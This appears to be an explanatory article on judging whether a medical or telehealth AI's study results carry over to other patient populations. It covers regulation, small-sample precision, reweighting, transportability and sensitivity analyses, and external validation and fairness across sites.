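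Rules for chatbots and other generative AI are at an earlier stage. In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on such devices and asked for comments on how to evaluate them before and after they go on sale. It plans to draft guidance this fiscal year. Walston and colleagues note that FDA approval or a European CE mark indicates that a product performs appropriately for its intended use, but not that it is safe and unbiased for particular groups of patients.

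The European Union's written rules go further. Article 10 of its Artificial Intelligence Act requires the data used to train and test a high-risk system to be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and to have suitable statistical properties for the people the system is intended to be used on. The data must also reflect the geographical and practical setting of that use. An AI intended for the general public in Germany could hardly meet these requirements with test data from young American app users alone.

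But the requirement does not yet apply to medical devices. According to the law firm Cooley, the July amendment postponed it from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. The amendment also lets the European Commission relax particular requirements where medical device law already provides equivalent protection.

The act does not define "sufficiently representative" numerically. Companies are supposed to be able to show compliance by following technical standards, but the standards are late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one, on quality management, had appeared and the rest were still under development. A telehealth company preparing for 2028 therefore has to decide for itself how much its cohort may differ from its target population.

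## Estimating how results would change in another population

Comparing a cohort with its target population shows which patients are under-represented, but not how much the AI's results would change if those patients were included in the right proportions. Researchers can sometimes estimate that change without running a new study. The estimate relies on results from the few under-represented patients who took part, so it depends heavily on how precise those results are.

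### Precision in small groups

If an AI makes no errors in a study, its true error rate may still be above zero, because rare errors may not have come up. With a true error rate of $p$, the probability of seeing no errors in $n$ visits is $(1-p)^n$. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the error rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Visits, all without an error | The true error rate could be as high as |
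|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 8 | 31% |

Finding no errors in 500 visits is fairly reassuring about the cohort as a whole. But if only 25 of the patients were over 75, that result would still be compatible with an error in one of every nine visits by people that age.

Even large studies have this problem. *Population-specific dementia risk prediction using deep transfer learning in diverse populations* reports a model's AUC (how well it ranks people by risk) separately by race. The 95% confidence interval was 0.834 to 0.853 for 94,473 White people and 0.827 to 0.961 for 1,610 Black people. The second interval is about seven times as wide, even though 1,610 people is more than three times the size of Doctronic's whole cohort.

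Detecting a gap between two groups takes more patients than most telehealth studies have. If the AI is right for a share $p_1$ of one group and $p_2$ of the other, the number needed from each group is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, [\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. By this formula, a study needs about 680 patients per group (1,360 in total) to detect a 5-point gap between 90% and 85%, and nearly 1,200 per group to detect one between 77% and 72%.

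Those totals assume equal groups. If one group makes up a tenth of the clinic's patients and the researchers sample visits at random, they need about 4,300 visits to detect the gap between 90% and 85%, including 430 from the smaller group. Researchers may therefore oversample a small group, including more of its members than its share of the patients would give. Equal groups require more patients from the smaller group (680 instead of 430) but less than a third as many visits overall. If experts have to mark every answer and need 20 minutes a case, as the Cedars-Sinai reviewers did, oversampling to get equal groups would save each reviewer nearly 1,000 hours.

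Oversampling can't add patients who aren't in the records. A study needs at least 400 patients from the smaller group to have an 80% chance of detecting this gap, however large the other group is. A clinic with 55 Black patients in its cohort would have to collect data for longer or combine its results with other clinics' results.

A deliberately unbalanced sample must be reweighted before it is used to calculate an overall figure. In the Cedars-Sinai study, Zeltzer and colleagues reviewed every disagreement between the AI and the physician but only about a third of the agreements, so they counted each reviewed agreement 3.08 times. Without that correction, disagreements would have made up 70% of the cases in the overall figure instead of 43%.

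### Reweighting the Cedars-Sinai results

The same kind of correction can estimate a study's result for a different mix of patients. At Cedars-Sinai, reviewers rated the AI's advice against the treating physician's decisions, and the AI's lead depended heavily on the patient's medical complaint.

| Complaint | AI rated better | Physician rated better | AI's net advantage | Weighted visits | Share of these visits | Share in an invented clinic |
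|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urinary | 40.8% | 9.2% | 31.6 points | 89.1 | 21.2% | 5% |
| Respiratory | 15.9% | 11.7% | 4.2 points | 298.8 | 71.1% | 95% |
| Vaginal | 14.4% | 14.4% | 0 points | 32.5 | 7.7% | 0% |

The AI's net advantage across the three groups is the weighted average of the advantages in each:

$$0.212 \times 31.6 + 0.711 \times 4.2 + 0.077 \times 0 = 9.7 \text{ points}$$

To reweight the result, we keep the advantage for each complaint and replace the shares. In the invented clinic, where nearly everyone has a cough, a cold or a sore throat, the calculation becomes

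$$0.05 \times 31.6 + 0.95 \times 4.2 = 5.6 \text{ points}$$

Each respiratory visit now counts about 1.34 times and each urinary visit about 0.24 times. These weights shrink the AI's lead by more than 40%, even though the AI's and the physicians' performance on each complaint is unchanged.

Both figures are quite uncertain. Zeltzer and colleagues give a confidence interval for each percentage but not for the AI's net advantage by complaint. By a rough calculation from their intervals, that advantage is between about 5 and 15 points with the original mix, and between about 0 and 11 points in the invented clinic. The fall of 4 points could be anywhere from about 1 to 7.

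The 95% and 5% are made up, so this example illustrates the effect of case mix and does not estimate the AI's advantage in any real population. The calculation also assumes that respiratory patients elsewhere resemble those at Cedars-Sinai, which would be wrong for a clinic whose coughing patients are mostly old and have heart failure or emphysema.

### Adjusting for many characteristics at once

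Adding characteristics to a table like this soon leaves some combinations without any patients. Five characteristics with four categories each produce 1,024 combinations, more than twice the number of visits in the Cedars-Sinai cohort. Researchers therefore use statistical models, which *Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research* groups into weighting, outcome modelling and combinations of the two.

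**Weighting by the probability of being in the cohort.** Researchers pool the cohort with a sample from the target population and fit a model that estimates, from people's characteristics, the probability $p$ that each person comes from the cohort. Each cohort patient then gets a weight equal to the odds of coming from the target instead:

$$w_i = \frac{1-p_i}{p_i}, \qquad \text{estimated accuracy in the target} = \frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

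Here $r_i$ is 1 if the AI was right about patient $i$ and 0 if it was wrong. Suppose the pool contains 1,000 people from each source. If 20 people over 75 who take several medicines come from the cohort and 180 from the target, $p$ is 0.1 and each of the 20 gets a weight of 9. If 400 healthy women under 40 come from the cohort and 100 from the target, each of the 400 gets a weight of 0.25.

The model also has to include combinations of characteristics, because a cohort can have the right shares of women and older people but very few older women. *Transporting Lung Cancer Screening Effects From National Lung Screening Trial* applies such weights to a screening trial and includes combinations such as race with sex and age with smoking status.

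This approach is appealing in practice because nobody has to mark the AI's answers for patients in the target population. Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, show that a sample of those patients' characteristics is enough, under assumptions discussed below. The relevant characteristics are those associated with the size of a model's errors, which they call "prediction error modifiers".

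Researchers can instead use **outcome modelling**. They use the cohort to model how the AI's chance of being right depends on a patient's characteristics, then apply this model to each person in the target sample and average the predictions. This tends to give more stable results than weighting, because no single patient gets a very large weight, but it depends on the outcome model being right.

**Combining the two.** A "doubly robust" estimate starts with the outcome model's average prediction for the target and adds the weighted average of its prediction errors in the cohort. The estimate is correct if either the outcome model or the weights are correct. In the invented example, accuracy is 90% in group A, 75% in group B and 85.5% in the target. If the outcome model predicts 90% for everyone, its predictions in the cohort are correct for group A and 15 points too high for group B. Correct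 weights make group B 30% of the total, so the average correction is −4.5 points, which brings the estimate down to 85.5%. If the outcome model is correct but the weights are wrong, the prediction errors average zero in both groups, so the weights don't affect the estimate.

*Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues, 2022) confirmed this pattern in simulations, where the unadjusted estimate of a model's error was 12% too low. The paper then tried the methods on a simple statistical model that predicts lung cancer. The cohort was 25,825 people from a screening trial, and the target sample was 189 people from a national health survey who met the trial's entry criteria. The survey did not record later cancer diagnoses. People in the trial were better educated and less racially diverse than those in the survey.

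All three methods put the model's error in the national population at about 0.05, substantially higher than the unadjusted figure, which would have made the model look too good. Error was measured by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened. The adjusted estimates are still fairly rough, with margins of error between 0.010 and 0.015, and weighting gave the least precise one.

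### Choosing the wrong target

Reweighting to an unsuitable target population can make an estimate worse. *Weight a Minute* (2025) simulated studies of a treatment and adjusted their results to several target populations, some of which poorly matched the patients of interest. The unadjusted result was biased, but less than several of the adjusted ones. Weighting to the general population on demographics alone left a substantial bias because that population differed so much from people with the disease.

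A telehealth company could easily choose the wrong target population by reweighting its cohort to match a state's census. The census includes people who rarely need a doctor, but the company's claim is about people who seek urgent care. Matching the census on age would weight children and healthy adults by their share of the population instead of their share of urgent-care visits. A health system's visit records would be a better target.

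### Characteristics nobody recorded

All these methods assume that, among people with the same measured characteristics, the AI does equally well in the cohort and the target population. That would be false if people who choose a text-based clinic describe the same symptoms more clearly than others do. Nobody can test the assumption with the study's own data.

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* shows how weights can fail for this reason. In its simulation, the decision to test a patient for a heart attack depended partly on a clinical signal missing from the model's data. Weights that accounted for the missing signal restored the model's ability to rank untested patients by risk, with an AUC of 0.638. Researchers working with real patient data would not have those weights, because a doctor's impression that someone looks ill often goes unrecorded.

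A sensitivity analysis measures how wrong the assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. In the example with groups A and B, reweighting gave an accuracy of 85.5% in the target population. Suppose the AI's odds of giving a right answer are lower for people outside the cohort than for cohort patients from the same group.

| Odds of a right answer, compared with similar cohort patients | Accuracy in the target |
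|---|---|
| The same | 85.5% |
| One-third lower | 80.0% |
| Half | 75.3% |

If a hospital would accept an accuracy of 80%, its staff can discuss whether a one-third reduction in the odds is plausible. Answering this still requires judgement, but the question is much more specific than whether the cohort is representative.

Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, developed a general version of this method, which varies the odds of the medical outcome that a model predicts. They applied it to a model of death within ten years after heart surgery. The source patients had declined to join a randomised trial, and the target population was the trial's surgery patients. In the source group, 18.6% died within ten years. When they assumed that the death rate in the target population was between half and double that, they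 estimated a Brier score between 0.11 and 0.27.

That range is wide enough to make the original estimate much less useful, but it is wide partly because Steingrimsson and colleagues assumed so little about the death rate. A telehealth company may be able to get a narrower range by using hospital records or disease registers, which can show, for example, how common pneumonia is among people with a cough in the target population, even if nobody has tested the AI on that population.

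### Why weights cannot supply missing patients

The methods also require that every kind of patient in the target population has some chance of appearing in the cohort. If people who need an interpreter make up 10% of the target and none of the cohort, their weight would be 10% divided by zero, which is undefined. Reweighting the other patients adds no information about how the AI performs through an interpreter.

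Researchers can still calculate upper and lower limits for the AI's accuracy in the target population. Suppose 10% of that population needs an interpreter and, after reweighting, the AI is right for 88% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is then between 79.2%, if it is wrong about everyone who needs an interpreter, and 89.2%, if it is right about all of them. Neither extreme is likely, but narrowing the range requires evidence from another source.

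This problem can be easy to miss with an outcome model, because the model will produce a prediction even for people unlike anyone in the cohort. If a model fitted to patients aged 18 to 60 estimates that accuracy falls by one point per decade, it will predict only a small drop for an 85-year-old, even though the cohort provides no evidence that the trend continues to that age.

A group that is present but very small causes a milder version of the same problem. If it makes up 2% of a cohort of 1,000 and 20% of the target population, each of its 20 members counts ten times in the reweighted result, and one wrong answer for any of them lowers overall accuracy by one percentage point. The reweighted result is about as precise as an unweighted one from 377 patients. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (2018) lists highly variable weights among the main practical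 difficulties. Researchers sometimes cap the weights, which makes the result more stable but leaves part of the imbalance uncorrected.

Synthetic patients don't solve the problem either. In *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness*, Kumar and Rose (2026) studied models that predict whether people admitted with heart failure will die in hospital. Their records from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston included 43,663 admissions, only 45 of them for Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients. They tried enlarging each racial and ethnic group to the size of the largest, either by copying real admissions or by generating artificial ones, which turned those 45 admissions into nearly 30,000.

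About six of the patients in the 45 real admissions died (13%), compared with 3–4% in the much larger Stanford group. A model trained on thousands of imitations of the Boston patients could therefore learn a death rate that was mostly due to chance. Kumar and Rose found that neither copying nor generating patients consistently improved the ranking of risk within groups, and some versions made it worse. If there are too few real patients, they write, "one should not expect that synthetic data alone can fix the problem".

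### A recent application to medical imaging

Weighting is a well-established way to adjust drug trial results, and researchers have begun to use it to test clinical AI. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) applied inverse probability weights to the test results of an AI that reads chest X-rays, and also compared matched patients. The weights accounted for clinical context, so that the AI would get less credit for identifying patients whose medical history already made a finding likely.

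| Finding on the X-ray | AUC, standard test | AUC, reweighted | AUC, matched patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.811 | 0.751 | 0.666 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.923 | 0.894 | 0.852 |
| Collapsed lung (pneumothorax) | 0.879 | 0.857 | 0.722 |
| Pneumonia | 0.707 | 0.692 | 0.624 |

Performance fell for all 13 findings, though for some the fall after reweighting was tiny. The AI's answers stayed the same, so the differences come entirely from which patients were counted and how much weight each received. The weights were meant to make the test harder, not to match a named population, so these figures don't predict performance at a particular hospital. They do show that a standard test set can overstate an AI's performance by containing many easy comparisons. The same could be true of a telehealth cohort in which most sore throats are obviously viral.

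No published telehealth evaluation seems to use these methods. K Health's large 2023 study would be a good candidate for them because it recorded age, sex, race and complaint.

### Testing at other sites

The most direct check is to test the AI on patients from the target population. The results are often worse than the original ones. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a review of models for intensive care, found that only a third of studies included a test on outside data. In those studies, the AUC often fell by nearly 0.05 to 0.1.

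*Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* compared AI with clinicians in real use. In the city or country where developers built the AI, its accuracy was 82.9% and the clinicians' was 77.3%. In other cities or countries, the AI's accuracy was 74.1% and the clinicians' was 76.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The clinicians did about equally well in both settings, which suggests that the patients elsewhere were not simply harder to diagnose, although the two sets of studies may have differed in other ways.

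A medical AI can perform well overall at an outside site and still perform poorly for one group. *Predictive Representativity* (2025) tested skin cancer classifiers on an outside set of images and found good overall accuracy but a steep fall in precision for darker-skinned patients. Precision is the share of the AI's cancer warnings that are correct, so a much larger share of these patients' warnings would have been false alarms.

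Another site won't necessarily have the right population either. *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* suggests that researchers describe the "validation gap" between the test they ran and their ideal test. It does not yet offer a way to measure this gap.

### Fairness at one site may not carry over

An AI that performs equally well for different groups at one hospital may not do so elsewhere. The best-known evidence is *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which trained 3,456 versions of an AI on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on images from Spain, Vietnam and elsewhere in the United States. It measured fairness by the gap between groups in the rate of missed disease.

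Versions that were more accurate in Boston were usually more accurate elsewhere too, but fairness carried over less consistently. Yang and colleagues looked at 16 combinations of a medical finding and a patient characteristic, such as a collapsed lung and race. In five, the versions with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in three more, the relationship between gaps in Boston and gaps elsewhere was positive but weak.

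In another of their tests, an AI trained at Stanford wrongly classified sick men and women as healthy at almost the same rate when tested at Stanford. When they tested it in Boston, this error became 3.9 percentage points more common for women and 0.8 points more common for men, which left a gap of about 3 points. Versions whose internal data contained the least information about a patient's age, sex or race had smaller gaps at new sites, on average, than versions chosen for having the smallest gap at the original hospital.

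These were image classifiers from 2024, and a chatbot that takes a history might behave differently. But gaps between groups can change from site to site even if the AI treats everyone alike, because they depend partly on case mix. For example, K Health's gap between men and women would probably be much smaller at a clinic where both sexes mostly had coughs. That clinic could also show a new gap between older and younger patients if the older ones had more complicated coughs.

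Kumar and Rose's newer work suggests that the problem persists. They trained models on the Boston records and on older Stanford records, then tested both on Stanford patients from 2021 to 2024. The benefits of giving small groups more weight varied with the type of model, the training hospital and the cut-off for calling a patient high-risk. In one case, the extra weight raised the share of deaths detected in some groups by up to 3 percentage points, but this gain disappeared when the researchers changed the cut-off.

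They also tested an existing equation based on national guidelines. At the cut-off they used, it detected none of the deaths in any racial or ethnic group, so there was no gap between groups. Its accuracy was still between 93% and 96%, because few patients died.

A telehealth company that moves into a new state or signs up a new hospital would therefore need to recheck both accuracy and the gaps between groups. If overall accuracy is about 85%, about 200 marked visits give a margin of error of 5 percentage points. The same precision for each of four groups takes about 800 visits, and the company would probably have to oversample the smaller groups to get 200 from each.
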